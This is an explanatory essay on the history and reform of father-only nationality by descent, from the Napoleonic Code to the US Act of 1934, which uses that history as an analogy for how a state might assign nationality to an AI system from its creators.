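# Father-only nationality, its reform, and the choice among an AI system's creators

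## Nationality by descent and the creators of an AI system

Nationality is the legal bond between a person and a state. A national can normally enter and live in the state's territory, carry its passport, ask its consuls for help abroad and, as an adult, vote and stand for office. The state can require the national's allegiance and, in some countries, military service. Some lawyers use "citizenship" only for the political rights and "nationality" only for the bond as other states see it, but most writers use the two words interchangeably.

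Most people acquire their nationality at birth, by one of two routes. Descent (*jus sanguinis*, "right of blood") gives a child the nationality of a parent. Birth on the territory (*jus soli*, "right of the soil") gives a child the nationality of the state where it is born, whoever its parents are. Canada and Brazil give nationality to nearly every child born there and also recognise descent. Japan relies almost wholly on descent. Germany gives nationality by descent and also to children born there to foreign parents who have lived in the country for years. Anyone who wants a different nationality later in life usually has to apply to the state, which decides whether to grant it.

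For much of modern history, a married couple's child took nationality by descent from the father alone. Most states have since abandoned that rule. No legislature has yet had to decide which creators should count if an AI system could one day take a nationality from the people and organisations that made it. The father-only rule is the nearest precedent for that choice.

### What a descent rule has to settle

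Each state decides under its own law who its nationals are, so French law does not determine whether a child is Brazilian. Because there are some two hundred separate sets of rules, a child can be born with two or three nationalities, or with none. A person is stateless if no state considers them a national under its law. Stateless people often cannot get a passport, may struggle to enrol in school or work legally, and have no state that must take them back.

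Nationality by descent depends on who counts as a parent, which is primarily a legal question rather than a biological one. Most legal systems treat the woman who gives birth as the mother and presume that her husband is the father. A man who donates sperm to a clinic is usually not a parent in law, although he contributes half the child's genes, while an adoptive parent is a full parent without any genetic tie. States disagree about this status, called legal parentage. When a couple from one country have a child through a surrogate in another, one state may regard the couple as the parents while the other regards the surrogate as the mother, and the child's nationality can depend on which view prevails.

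The rule also has to say which parent counts when the parents hold different nationalities. Either parent may pass on nationality in most states today. The father-only rule was another answer, and it commonly came with a mirror-image provision under which a child born outside marriage followed the mother. (Some critics object to inheriting nationality at all, from either parent, which is a separate quarrel.)

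Some children cannot get a nationality from their parents, who may be stateless, unknown, or unable to pass on the nationality they hold. British citizens who got their own status by descent cannot, as a rule, transmit it automatically to a child born abroad. Japan gives nationality by birth on its soil only when the parents are unknown or stateless, so a baby born there to two such citizens has no nationality until someone registers it as British. The 1961 Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness is meant to close gaps like this by requiring states that join it to provide a nationality, at birth or on later application, for children born on their territory who would otherwise have none. Descent rules therefore usually come with a fallback, and how much harm a narrow descent rule can do depends on how good the fallback is.

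### What AI systems are in law

None of this can apply to an AI system unless the system can hold a nationality in its own right, which at present it cannot. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, start from the distinction most legal systems draw between subjects, which have rights and duties, and objects, which have neither. They report that AI systems are objects everywhere the law has ruled on the matter. When an object does harm, courts look for a subject to hold responsible. If a dog bites someone, for example, its owner is held responsible. In litigation over Tesla's self-driving software, the court examined what the driver and the company had done and did not treat the car itself as potentially responsible. The US Copyright Office accepts only legal persons as copyright holders, and the Patent Office rejects applications that name an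 AI system as the inventor.

Some objects, such as ships and aircraft, have a kind of nationality. International law assigns each to the state that registers it. This establishes which state has jurisdiction over a ship but gives the ship itself no rights. The nationality of the shipyard is irrelevant, so a tanker built in South Korea for a Greek owner can fly the flag of Panama.

Alexander and colleagues argue that an AI system could become a subject only as one of two very different kinds of person. One kind is the fictional person, such as a company. "Fictional" here comes from the Latin *fingere*, to make, and does not mean unreal. A company exists as surely as money does, but it exists because law arranges the rights and duties of some human beings in a certain way. In their view, the same is true of New Zealand's Whanganui River, which newspapers often describe as a legal person. The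 person is a governing body of Māori and government representatives, and the water remains an object. Law can also abolish fictional persons, and their rights last as long as public policy favours them.

Human beings are non-fictional persons. They exist before any official act, and the law recognises them, normally by registering their birth. They have some rights, such as freedom from slavery, that no state may take away. Alexander and colleagues summarise the contrast by saying that law *constitutes* fictional persons and *recognises* non-fictional ones. In their example of a grandfather who runs an art supply shop, a court can dissolve the business but not the grandfather.

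Nationality by birth fits only the second of these. Alexander and colleagues do not write this themselves, but it is a small inference from the distinction. Companies get their nationality from the place of registration or of the head office. If two Brazilians register a company in Ireland, the company is Irish, and nobody thinks that it has been deprived of a Brazilian inheritance. Its founders picked its nationality when they picked where to create it. Nationality by descent, by contrast, can only be given to an individual who already exists, and it depends on how that individual came to exist and from whom.

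Nationality rules would fit even a qualifying AI system only roughly. Alexander and colleagues point out that such systems are not born, and suggest that a court or an agency issue an "existence certificate" in place of a birth certificate. They also raise questions about what the certificate would refer to, since developers copy, retrain and merge models, and a single running instance may draw on servers in several countries at once. Because an instance may have no single territory, birth on the territory is an awkward rule for AI, which is partly why descent from the makers is the more natural rule to consider.

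Alexander and colleagues cautiously conclude that current language models should still be classed as objects. They think some future systems, more humanlike ones that people want to marry or name in their wills, might be better classed as non-fictional persons. They argue that this would keep the legal system coherent, and they make no assumption about whether machines have feelings.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) oppose the two-way split. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, they treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer for practical reasons and can take apart and reassemble for new cases. On that view, a legislature could give an AI system some part of nationality without first deciding what sort of being it is. Alexander and colleagues think such hybrids confuse a role that a state can confer, such as being a judge, with being a person,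 which is what qualifies someone for roles. This dispute only partly affects the choice among creators. A state that followed Leibo and colleagues and tied nationality to the makers would still have to say which makers. But it could more easily defend a choice made purely for convenience, since on the pragmatic view convenience is a respectable reason for conferring a status.

### Could, must and should

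In *From Slaves to Synths?*, the law professor Simon Chesterman (2026) argues that most legal systems could grant AI legal personality, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. He thinks that if one state granted this status, others would probably accept it. His objections are both practical and moral. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell crash victims to collect from the car, which owns nothing. He also sees no evidence that any AI system is conscious, and thinks that granting rights to a system because it speaks fluently would "mistake eloquence for experience". He leaves the question open for future systems that might provide such evidence.

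The last part of that is contested, but the practical part is harder to dismiss, and Alexander and colleagues agree with it for current systems. The two works disagree about how likely a change is and how welcome it would be.

Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), which counts similar bills in twelve US states since 2022. Oklahoma's lower house passed such a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). A bill in the Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*, would go further and declare AI systems nonsentient. The bans change little today because AI systems had no rights to lose, and their main effect is to stop judges from recognising any.

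Argentina's government has been moving in the other direction, though only for fictional persons. Its bill on "non-human corporations" would allow companies run by AI, but Stanciuc reported in July, in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), that it required a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. In August the government retreated from the idea of companies with no human participation and agreed that each must have a responsible person, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). The plan was still a bill in late September, when ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reported experts' attacks on it. An Argentine AI company would be Argentine because it registered there, not by descent from anyone.

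### The robot Sophia

On 25 October 2017, at an investment conference, Saudi Arabia gave citizenship, at least in name, to Sophia, a talking humanoid robot. According to Cato Unbound's *Citizen Robot*, an essay written soon afterwards, the award followed a public interview in which the robot played down fears of an AI takeover. Hanson Robotics, a firm with American origins, built the robot at its base in Hong Kong.

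Saudi Arabia granted Sophia citizenship much as a state might honour a distinguished foreigner. Sophia had no claim to it by descent or birthplace. Nationality taken from its makers would have been either American, through the founder, or whatever nationality attaches to a Hong Kong firm. Its birthplace would also have connected it to Hong Kong. At the time of the grant, Saudi Arabia's own law passed nationality mainly through fathers.

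The grant's legal effect is unclear, as Alexander and colleagues note, and the Cato Unbound essay raises the question of whether anyone could still own a robot that was a citizen. Chesterman considers the grant a publicity stunt, like Tokyo's grant of online "residency" in the same year to a chatbot presented as a seven-year-old boy. Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, call the citizenship "honorary", which seems about right. Sophia's case prompted them to include nationality among eleven possible rights for machines in an online survey of 1,270 people. Respondents initially rejected every right except protection from cruel treatment, but they became less opposed after reading a short text, such as one about rivers and companies that already have rights.

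Sophia's case is therefore a poor precedent for nationality by descent. It shows that a state can announce a machine's citizenship whenever it likes, but not what a maker can pass on.

### The comparison and its running case

The comparison with the father-only rule assumes a state that recognises an AI system as a person in its own right, lets nationality pass from creators, and accepts that a company, which is nobody's parent in human law, can be a source of nationality. No state meets any of these conditions. The comparison is therefore only an analogy between the structures of two rules, each of which lets only one of the several parties who made something together pass on a nationality to it. The analogy does not imply that an AI system, or an engineer, has suffered what married women suffered. Chesterman fairly warns that equating AI with oppressed human beings risks trivialising the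 achievement of human rights.

Suppose that a company of State A builds a model, that its principal engineer is a national of State B, and that a partner laboratory in State C shares the work. Who counts as a creator is debatable. The engineer surely has a claim, but the company may have hundreds of other engineers, as well as suppliers of data and chips. Suppose also that all three states recognise the model as a person and agree to count the company, the engineer and the laboratory as its creators.

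If all three states adopt an employer-only rule, under which nationality passes only from the company that employed the makers, the model is a national of State A only. State B does not grant it nationality, although one of State B's citizens did more than any other person to make it. Under a lead-laboratory rule, which counts only the principal organisation in a joint project, the model is a national of State A if the company led and of State C if the partner did. The engineer's citizenship doesn't count in either case. Under an any-creator rule, the model is a national of all three states.

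If State A instead passes a law like Utah's and refuses to recognise any AI system as a person, the model loses one nationality and keeps two under the any-creator rule. Under the employer-only rule it has none, because States B and C consider only the company, and the company's state grants the model no nationality. Similarly, the father-only rule could leave a child with a stateless father and a citizen mother stateless in the mother's own country.

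## Father-only descent and dependent nationality before 1918

The father-only rule usually existed alongside dependent nationality, under which a woman took her husband's nationality when she married and lost her own. A couple therefore normally shared one nationality by the time they had children. If a Frenchwoman married a Dutchman in 1850, she became Dutch, and their children were Dutch too. Nobody had to ask whether she could pass French nationality to her children, because she no longer had it.

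At the start of the twentieth century, most governments took this arrangement for granted. The UN human rights office's *Report on discrimination against women on nationality-related matters* (2013) traces it to a worry about divided loyalties and to the assumption that a family should have the husband's nationality. The father-only rule had a separate effect mainly when a wife had kept her own nationality or her husband had none to pass on.

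### The French, British and American laws

The French Civil Code of 1804 passed nationality from father to child and made a wife's nationality depend on her husband's. In the English translation in Milestone Documents' *Napoleonic Code*, a child born abroad "of a Frenchman" is French (Article 10). A foreign woman who marries a Frenchman follows "the condition of her husband" (Article 12), and so does a Frenchwoman who marries a foreigner (Article 19). If her foreign husband died, the Frenchwoman could become French again if she lived in France, or came back with the government's permission and declared that she meant to stay. A foreigner's child born in France could claim French nationality only in the year after coming of age.

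Under Article 19, a Frenchwoman who married a foreigner lost her French nationality, but nothing guaranteed that her husband's state would accept her. French legislators changed the law in 1889. From then on, a Frenchwoman stayed French if she did not acquire her husband's nationality by marriage (Criminocorpus, *Le code civil*, 2024).

Britain relied mainly on birth on the territory and used descent, through fathers, for children born abroad. Under section 10 of the UK Parliament's *Naturalization Act 1870*, a married woman belonged to whatever state her husband belonged to "for the time being", so her nationality changed whenever his did. If a British husband naturalised in Argentina ten years into the marriage, British law from then on treated his wife as Argentine too. She could not have made the same change herself. The Act allowed people to give up British nationality, or exchange it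 for another, only if they were under no "disability", which Parliament defined as being an "infant, lunatic, idiot, or married woman". Under the UK Parliament's *British Nationality and Status of Aliens Act 1914*, the wife of an alien was an alien. As later amended, the Act let a British woman stay British if her marriage did not give her the husband's nationality.

The United States also gave nationality to nearly everyone born on its territory, so American descent rules mattered only for births abroad. *An Act to secure the Right of Citizenship to Children of Citizens* (1855) gave citizenship to children born abroad if their fathers were citizens who had lived in the United States. It did not mention mothers. The Act also made a foreign woman a citizen if she was married to a citizen and "might lawfully be naturalized" herself, which in 1855 meant that she had to be white. Under *An Act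 In reference to the expatriation of citizens and their protection* (1907), an American woman who married a foreigner took his nationality and could resume her own only when the marriage ended.

### Coverture, and countries without it

Coverture was the common-law doctrine that marriage merged a wife's legal identity into her husband's. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that "the husband and wife are one person in law" and that the woman's separate legal existence is suspended during the marriage. Under this doctrine, a wife had little basis for holding a nationality separate from her husband's. In *Illegitimate Borders*, the legal scholar Kristin Collins describes how Congress brought the principle into American nationality law in 1855 and preserved it there in 1907.

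But coverture is a limited explanation, because France had the rule first and did not have coverture. A French wife remained a legal person and could make a will without anyone's permission. The Code nevertheless gave her husband authority over her. She owed him obedience, had to live wherever he chose, and needed his consent to go to court or sell property. While the marriage lasted, the father alone exercised parental control over the children.

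England also fits the coverture explanation poorly, because it had coverture for centuries before a wife's nationality depended on her husband's. Under the old common law, a subject's allegiance was permanent, and marrying a foreigner did not end it. Parliament made the foreign wives of British men British in 1844, but it did not strip British women of their nationality for marrying foreigners until 1870, sixty-six years after the French Code.

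Before Congress intervened, American judges working from the same doctrine disagreed about whether a woman lost her citizenship by marrying a foreigner. In 1883, a federal court in Michigan treated such a marriage as enough to end her citizenship, a ruling Collins considers influential. But in *Comitis v. Parkerson*, a federal court held that a citizen could not lose her citizenship unless she left the country and settled elsewhere.

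So coverture was probably more a convenient justification for the rule in English-speaking countries than its cause. French, British and American law all gave a husband legal authority over his wife and children. It is uncertain how old the nationality rule is. The International Law Association's *Final Report on Women’s Equality and Nationality in International Law* (2000) notes a dispute over whether it had long been implicit in patriarchal law or was a fairly recent addition. The English dates support the second view, at least for women who married foreigners.

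### Why an unmarried mother could pass on her nationality

In nineteenth-century American law, as Collins describes it, a child born in marriage took the father's name, status and domicile (legal home), and the mother had few rights over the child. The strict common law had treated a child born outside marriage as *nullius filius*, nobody's child, but by the early nineteenth century many American states tied the child to its mother, letting it inherit from her and requiring her to support it. Botswana's nationality law, which a citizen challenged in court in the early 1990s, similarly let a father or an unmarried mother pass on citizenship, but not a married mother.

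Childbirth identifies a married mother as clearly as an unmarried one, so uncertainty about who the mother was cannot explain this. If proof had been the concern, the mother's nationality should have counted in both cases, since the father's link to the child was harder to establish. Instead, the law presumed that a married woman's husband was the father and gave his nationality priority over hers.

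The difficulty of proving an unmarried man's paternity explains part of the pattern, but it did not decide every case involving unmarried parents. In *Guyer v. Smith*, an 1864 Maryland case that Collins examines, nobody denied that John Guyer, an American, was the father of Benjamin and James, who were born on the Caribbean island of St. Barthélemy. The citizenship statute then in force covered the children of citizens and did not mention marriage. The judges still held that the brothers were not citizens, because the evidence suggested that their father had never married their mother, who was reportedly of African descent.

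Widows are perhaps even better evidence. Under the British Act of 1870, a father who naturalised could bring his resident minor children into British nationality with him, but a mother could do so only if she was a widow. The French reform of 1889 similarly extended the naturalisation of a father, or of a "surviving" mother, to minor children. A husband's death did not make his wife's motherhood more certain, but it did make her the head of the household. American officials who drafted a new nationality code in 1938 explained in almost the same terms that an unmarried mother's child should have her citizenship because she "stands in the place of the father".

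Married mothers were therefore excluded because the husband was the legal head of the family, but this does not fully explain how officials treated unmarried mothers. Collins found that American officials began recognising the foreign-born children of unmarried American mothers as citizens around the 1910s, when the statute still mentioned only fathers. The officials' memoranda mostly discuss practical concerns. Officials regarded mothers as the natural carers of such children and did not want to separate them at the Canadian border. Taking the mother's status did not always benefit the child. Slave states had long used the same principle to ensure that the child of an enslaved woman was a slave, whoever the father was.

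### A mother from X, a father from Y, a child born in Z

Suppose a woman from State X and a man from State Y have a child in State Z. X and Y both apply dependent nationality, and under both states' laws a married couple's child takes the father's nationality and an unmarried woman's child takes hers. Z gives no nationality at birth to the children of foreigners.

| Parents | Father | Mother's nationality at the birth | Child's nationality |
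|---|---|---|---|
| Married | National of Y, able to pass it on | Y | Y |
| Married | Stateless | None | None |
| Married | National of Y, barred from passing it on | Y | None |
| Unmarried | Known national of Y | X | X |
| Unmarried | Unknown | X | X |
| Unmarried | Stateless or barred | X | X |

When the father is an ordinary national of Y, the system works as its designers intended. If the couple marry, the mother becomes a national of Y, the child is born a national of Y, and the family has a single nationality. If they do not marry, the child takes X from its mother, whether or not the father is known. If they marry later, Y may treat the child as legitimate and as its own national. The table has no row for a married couple with an unknown father because the husband is presumed to be the father.

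A father could realistically be stateless. Under the French Code of 1804, a Frenchman who settled abroad with no intention of returning lost his nationality even if he had not acquired another. If the woman from X marries such a man, X takes away her nationality and he has none to give her, so their child gets no nationality from either parent. If X has copied the French reform of 1889, she keeps her nationality in these circumstances, but she still cannot pass it to the child. Because she is married, X determines the child's nationality only by the father's.

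Under the American Act of 1855, some citizen fathers could not pass their citizenship to their children. Suppose a man was born in Switzerland to an American father who had once lived in the United States. The son was American by descent but had never been there. In 1860 he married a Frenchwoman, who became an American citizen under American law and therefore lost her French nationality under French law. When they had a child in Switzerland, the United States refused it citizenship because the father had never lived in the country. Although both parents were American citizens, the child had no nationality unless Swiss law provided one.

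In each of these bad cases the child would have been better off if its parents had not married, because the unmarried mother would have kept her nationality and could have passed it on. Changing Z also helps. A child born in the United States is American whatever its parents' position. One born in the France of 1804 can eventually claim French nationality, but may spend its whole childhood stateless.

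### Mackenzie v. Hare

Ethel Mackenzie was born in California and had always lived there. In August 1909 she married Gordon Mackenzie, a British subject who also lived in California and intended to stay. When she applied to register to vote in San Francisco in January 1913, the election board refused on the ground that she had lost her American citizenship by marrying him.

Mackenzie argued that Congress had meant the 1907 Act for citizens living abroad, and that if it did apply to her it was unconstitutional. She was a citizen by birth. Her lawyer said Congress could recognise her departure if she chose to leave, but it could not take away her citizenship for something that was neither a crime nor emigration.

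In *Mackenzie v. Hare* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Mackenzie. Justice Joseph McKenna found the statute too explicit to interpret narrowly, since it covered "any American woman who marries a foreigner", with no exception for those who stayed in the United States. He assumed that Congress could not change a person's citizenship without that person's agreement, and he expressed sympathy with her wish to keep hers. But he held that she had agreed by marrying voluntarily, knowing the legal consequence, and that Congress could treat such a marriage as equivalent to emigrating for as long as it lasted.

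McKenna gave two justifications for letting Congress do this. The first was the "ancient principle" of the identity of husband and wife. He reasoned that their unity could make it a public concern to merge their identities and "give dominance to the husband". The second was foreign policy, because a citizen's marriage to a foreigner could involve the government in embarrassments and disputes with other states, and a sovereign nation needed the power to avoid them. No justice dissented on the merits, though James McReynolds thought the Court had no jurisdiction.

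The argument from consent is weak. A legislature can attach almost any penalty to a lawful act, announce it in advance and then say that whoever performs the act has chosen the penalty. Mackenzie's counsel raised this objection, and McKenna answered only that marriage to a foreigner has international consequences like those of emigration. But an American man who married a British woman performed the same voluntary act, with the same foreign connection, and kept his citizenship. Neither consent nor diplomacy explains that difference, so it must rest on the husband's "dominance". It is also hard to see a diplomatic danger in this marriage, between two settled residents of California. If Gordon Mackenzie had naturalised, his wife would have become an American again under the 1855 rule, but her own wishes made no difference while the marriage lasted.

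### The case for one nationality per family

Defenders of these rules cited practical problems as well as the husband's authority. In 1900, a family abroad whose parents had different nationalities might need help from two consuls, either of whom could refuse to act for half the household. A government could expel one spouse and not the other. If their countries went to war, husband and wife became enemies in law, and their son might owe military service to both sides. Giving the whole family one nationality avoided these problems. It also suited the way most married people lived, since a wife commonly moved to her husband's country and the law often obliged her to live where he did.

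The argument could also be made for children. Wilbur Carr, a senior State Department official, wrote in the early 1930s that when an American woman settled in her foreign husband's country, the children were likely to take on its "national character". On this view they were essentially foreigners from the American standpoint, and a rule of descent through the father merely recognised where they belonged.

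The benefit to states was probably the strongest point in the rule's favour, because it does not depend on any view about women. Marriages between people of different nationalities were bound to cause conflicts unless the states' laws fitted together. "Follow the husband" was simple, and every state could apply it in the same way. OHCHR explains that if both countries apply dependent nationality, the wife loses one nationality and gains another, but she risks statelessness if her country applies it and his does not. A defender could reasonably reply that the solution was for more states to adopt the rule. Counsel for the San Francisco election board told the Supreme Court that this had practically happened already, and cited French, Dutch, Ottoman and Russian law.

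Some lawyers continued to find this argument persuasive. In 1924 a committee of the International Law Association recommended that a wife should normally follow her husband's nationality. It appealed to "the happiness of family life" and said that a wife "joins a new family with her eyes open".

The case had gaps even on its own terms. States needed a common rule to coordinate, but it did not have to favour husbands. The lawyer Ernest Schuster had pointed out to the same association a year earlier that domestic laws were beginning to let wives choose, so anyone who cared about uniformity should now support choice. States also tolerated double nationality more than the argument implied. The British Act of 1870 expressly let people born as subjects of two states renounce British nationality as adults, though married women, being under a legal disability, could not. Officials did not always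 state their motives. Collins shows that when American women sought the right to pass on citizenship in the 1920s and 1930s, officials who talked about family unity also worried, in internal memoranda, that equal treatment would let in more children of Asian descent.

### How the rule travelled

Britain spread its version through ordinary imperial administration. The government of India published the 1870 Act at Simla on 10 August, three months after it passed, as a statute affecting British India. New Zealand's colonial government printed the text in the NZ Gazette in February 1871 as *The Naturalization Act, 1870*. Colonial legislatures could pass their own naturalisation laws, but these applied only within the colony and the Crown could disallow them.

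The French rules spread as part of the Civil Code, which became a model for the codes of more than twenty nations, according to The Napoleon Series. French armies and colonial officials imposed the Code in some places, and independent governments elsewhere borrowed it because they wanted a modern code.

When British colonies became independent, they often kept the British wording on descent. The independence constitutions of Kenya, Barbados and Malaysia all gave citizenship to children born abroad through their fathers. Independent legislatures also chose such rules themselves. Botswana's parliament enacted the provision that stopped married mothers from passing on citizenship in the 1980s, nearly two decades after British rule ended. Colonial rule explains why these countries had the template and lawyers trained to use it, but not every decision to keep it. The Ottoman and Russian empires,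 neither of which was a European colony, had also made a wife's nationality follow her husband's.

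## Married women's own nationality, 1918 to 1957

In 1918 a wife followed her husband's nationality almost everywhere in Europe and North America, but several South American republics had never adopted the rule. Soviet Russia gave married women the same nationality rights as men that year. By 1931 seventeen more countries, among them Belgium, the United States, France, Turkey and China, had moved in the same direction, according to women's organisations in a report printed in the League of Nations' *Nationality of Women* (1931). Most of these reforms dealt with the wife's own nationality, and most governments took much longer to address whether she could pass it to a child.

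### The Cable Act

After American women won the vote in 1920, losing citizenship on marriage meant losing the vote too, which made the rule harder to defend. The U.S. *Cable Act* (1922) ended the general rule of 1907. An American woman who married a foreigner now kept her citizenship unless she renounced it in court. A foreign woman who married an American no longer became a citizen automatically. She had to naturalise, but needed only one year's residence instead of five.

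A woman who married an "alien ineligible to citizenship" still lost her own citizenship, and she could not naturalise while the marriage lasted. Eligibility depended on race, and in the same year the Supreme Court held that Japanese immigrants were not white and so could not naturalise, as the Densho Encyclopedia's *Cable Act* recounts. An American-born woman of Japanese descent who married a Japanese immigrant could not naturalise even after the marriage ended, because her own race barred her. Such women organised against the rule, and one of them, Suma Sugi, lobbied to change the law.

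Officials could also presume that a wife had given up her citizenship if she lived for two years in her husband's country, or for five years anywhere outside the United States. The U.S. Congress did not restore citizenship to women who had already lost it by marrying. A woman in Ethel Mackenzie's position had to apply for naturalisation in the country where she had always lived. Congress amended the Act in 1930 and 1931, and by June 1932 the State Department could report that American women neither gained nor lost nationality by marrying.

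The reform of 1922 made matters worse for some children. Lester Orfield's *The Citizenship Act of 1934* explains that, before 1922, an American woman who had lost her citizenship by marriage could resume it when the marriage ended, which could also make her foreign-born children citizens. A woman who married a foreigner after 1922 kept her citizenship, so she could not make her children citizens by resuming it. Her children born abroad had a foreign father, so the old descent statute did not cover them, and they had to naturalise separately. The U.S. Supreme Court later confirmed, in *Montana v. Kennedy*, that an American mother could not pass on citizenship under that statute to a child born abroad in 1906 to a foreign father.

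### The Hague articles

Reform in one country could also leave a woman from another stateless. In *The Nationality of Married Women*, the British barrister and suffragist Chrystal Macmillan (1931) described a Mrs A., a British woman whose American husband did business in Britain. British law took away her nationality when she married, and she could not become American until she had lived in the United States for a year, which she had not done. She paid British taxes but could not vote. When she came through customs with her sons, aged two and five, she had to leave them with a kind stranger in the British queue while she went through the queue for aliens.

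Governments met at The Hague in March and April 1930, under the League of Nations, to write a treaty on conflicts between nationality laws. Their expert advisers had already ruled out ambitious reform. In 1926 the Polish lawyer Szymon Rundstein had considered a draft treaty from the International Women's Suffrage Alliance and judged it "premature" because he did not think continental European states would accept it. He nevertheless wrote that the conflicts would disappear if every state let a wife keep her nationality unless she chose her husband's.

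The *Convention on Certain Questions Relating to the Conflict of Nationality Law* (1930) has four articles on wives. Under Article 8, a state may still take away a woman's nationality when she marries a foreigner, but only if she acquires his. Article 9 sets the same condition for taking away her nationality when her husband changes his during the marriage. Under Article 10, his naturalisation changes her nationality only if she consents. Under Article 11, a widow or divorced woman who lost her nationality by marrying can recover it only by applying, and if she recovers it, she loses the one she gained from her husband.

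These rules would have kept Mrs A. British, because her husband's country had not accepted her. Articles 9 and 10 together also gave a wife something close to a choice when her husband naturalised abroad. If she withheld her consent, she did not acquire the new nationality and so could not lose the old one. Five signatories refused to accept Article 10 for this or similar reasons. The Netherlands objected that husband and wife might end up with different nationalities.

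A woman still had no say in how marriage itself affected her nationality. If Mrs A. had married an Italian, Italian law would have made her Italian and Britain could have taken away her British nationality. Macmillan complained that a woman's nationality still depended on her husband's country rather than her own will.

The conference's nationality committee adopted Article 8 by thirty-two votes to two. It also recommended, by twenty-seven votes to two, that states study whether they could introduce equality of the sexes and stop changing a wife's nationality without her consent. The United States voted against the Convention as a whole, partly because it found the articles on wives unsatisfactory.

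Women's organisations had held a large demonstration in The Hague and sent deputations to the conference, and most of them opposed the result. A year later, they argued in a joint report to the League of Nations that a treaty based on the wife's subordinate position would give that position new authority, even in countries already abandoning it. They answered the usual objection that equality would multiply conflicts between laws much as Rundstein had, by saying that every state could adopt the new rule. They answered the argument about family unity by saying that imposing one nationality on a household could not make it harmonious.

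The League of Nations' *Nationality of Women* (1932) contains the governments' replies. Japan and Siam (now Thailand) defended a single nationality per family on principle. Belgium saw a practical obstacle, although it already let wives keep their nationality and had proposed part of the recommendation on equality. It calculated that a general treaty would need about thirty states, and that only nineteen had laws close to the principle. It concluded that states would have to change their own laws before changing the treaty. Germany added that reopening the text would give governments an excuse to put off the modest reforms it required.

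Events in Britain give some support to the campaigners' fear that governments would adopt a modest treaty and go no further. Before the conference, the Foreign Secretary had written that the government favoured a wife's right to her own nationality. In November 1930 the House of Commons gave a second reading, without a vote, to a bill from Ethel Bentham and Victor Cazalet that would have granted this right. The Home Secretary praised the principle but offered a weaker bill based on the Hague articles, because the rest of the Empire had not agreed to more. On 28 June 1932 Australia told the League that it would let wives keep their nationality if Britain and the other dominions did the same. Two days later Britain told the League that going further depended on other governments, especially those of the Commonwealth. Britain and Canada then amended their laws to match the Hague articles and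 kept the general rule.

Making nationality law uniform across the empire had already harmed some women. Macmillan reports that Australian and New Zealand women could once remain British after marrying foreigners, but lost that right when their parliaments brought their laws into line with Britain's.

The Hague Convention took effect on 1 July 1937, according to the United Nations' *Convention on Certain Questions Relating to the Conflict of Nationality Laws*. It helped women like Mrs A. sooner than a treaty on full equality could have, but its chapter on children gave mothers no right to pass on nationality.

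### Everything at once, or one right at a time

The joint report of 1931 came from a committee of eight organisations that the League had invited to consult one another. The French lawyer Maria Vérone chaired the committee, and Dorothy Evans of Equal Rights International was its secretary. Alice Paul and Doris Stevens, both Americans, signed for the Inter-American Commission of Women. The committee asked for a new treaty that made no distinction between men and women and gave neither parent's nationality preference in deciding the child's.

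Two organisations signed with qualifications. Macmillan signed for the International Federation of University Women, which supported the report on a woman's own nationality and took no position on children, because it had never decided the matter. Margery Corbett Ashby signed for the International Alliance of Women for Suffrage and Equal Citizenship, on the understanding that "equality" included a wife's right to an independent nationality. This condition presumably ruled out a law that treated the sexes equally by stripping both husbands and wives of their nationality on marriage.

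Paul and Stevens wanted a single rule to settle the nationality of wives, descent through mothers and every other nationality question. Macmillan had spent years on the narrower demand in the Bentham–Cazalet bill, which dealt with a woman's own nationality and not with descent. She did not oppose the wider aim, and disagreed with them mostly about how much to insist on. Her pamphlet records that the Alliance and the International Council of Women had asked the Hague conference to prefer neither parent.

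The committee's own tables show why a cautious campaigner might have compromised. In June 1931 nineteen countries let a woman keep her nationality when she married a foreigner. Only five treated men and women alike in every nationality matter, including descent: Argentina, Chile, Paraguay, Uruguay and the Soviet Union. In some countries, parents were equal mainly because birthplace decided a child's nationality and neither parent passed it on by blood. Vérone's committee still saw no reason to compromise, since a state that was not ready could join an equal treaty with reservations and withdraw them later.

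### Montevideo and the American Act of 1934

Paul and Stevens got their rule in December 1933, when the American states met at Montevideo. The International Conference of American States' *Convention on the Nationality of Women* (1933) has one substantive sentence, which begins "There shall be no distinction based on sex as regards nationality" and applies to both legislation and practice. The rule covers children's nationality without mentioning children, because a law that lets only fathers pass on nationality distinguishes by sex.

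Some countries signed the Convention without committing to change their laws. Honduras accepted it subject to its own constitution and laws, which left it free to change nothing, and El Salvador said it would first consider whether to reform its law. By 1953, nineteen of the twenty countries represented at Montevideo had signed and eleven had ratified, according to the Mexican campaigner Amalia de Castillo Ledón, whose remarks appear in the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1953). She said that only one American country still took away a woman's nationality when she married, and then only if she automatically acquired another. The treaty deserves only part of the credit, since several South American countries had never had the rule. Delegates from at least five countries, including Argentina, Latvia and New Zealand, put the text before the League Assembly,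 according to the League of Nations' *Convention on the Nationality of Women* (1935), but no worldwide version followed.

On 24 May 1934 the US Senate consented to the Montevideo Convention, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed a new citizenship law. Alice Paul had drafted the bill, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Cable Act Grants Women Citizenship Independent of Husband’s Status*. A House committee had defeated an earlier version by fifteen votes to four in 1933, after opponents argued that it would admit too many citizens and increase dual nationality. Secretary of State Cordell Hull had also opposed it, because he wanted to revise nationality law as a whole rather than piecemeal.

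The U.S. Congress' *An Act To amend the law relative to citizenship and naturalization* (1934) gave citizenship to a child born abroad whose "father or mother or both" were citizens, if the citizen parent had once lived in the United States. It applied only to children born after it passed. If one parent was a foreigner, the child also had to live in the United States for the five years before turning eighteen and take an oath of allegiance within six months of turning twenty-one.

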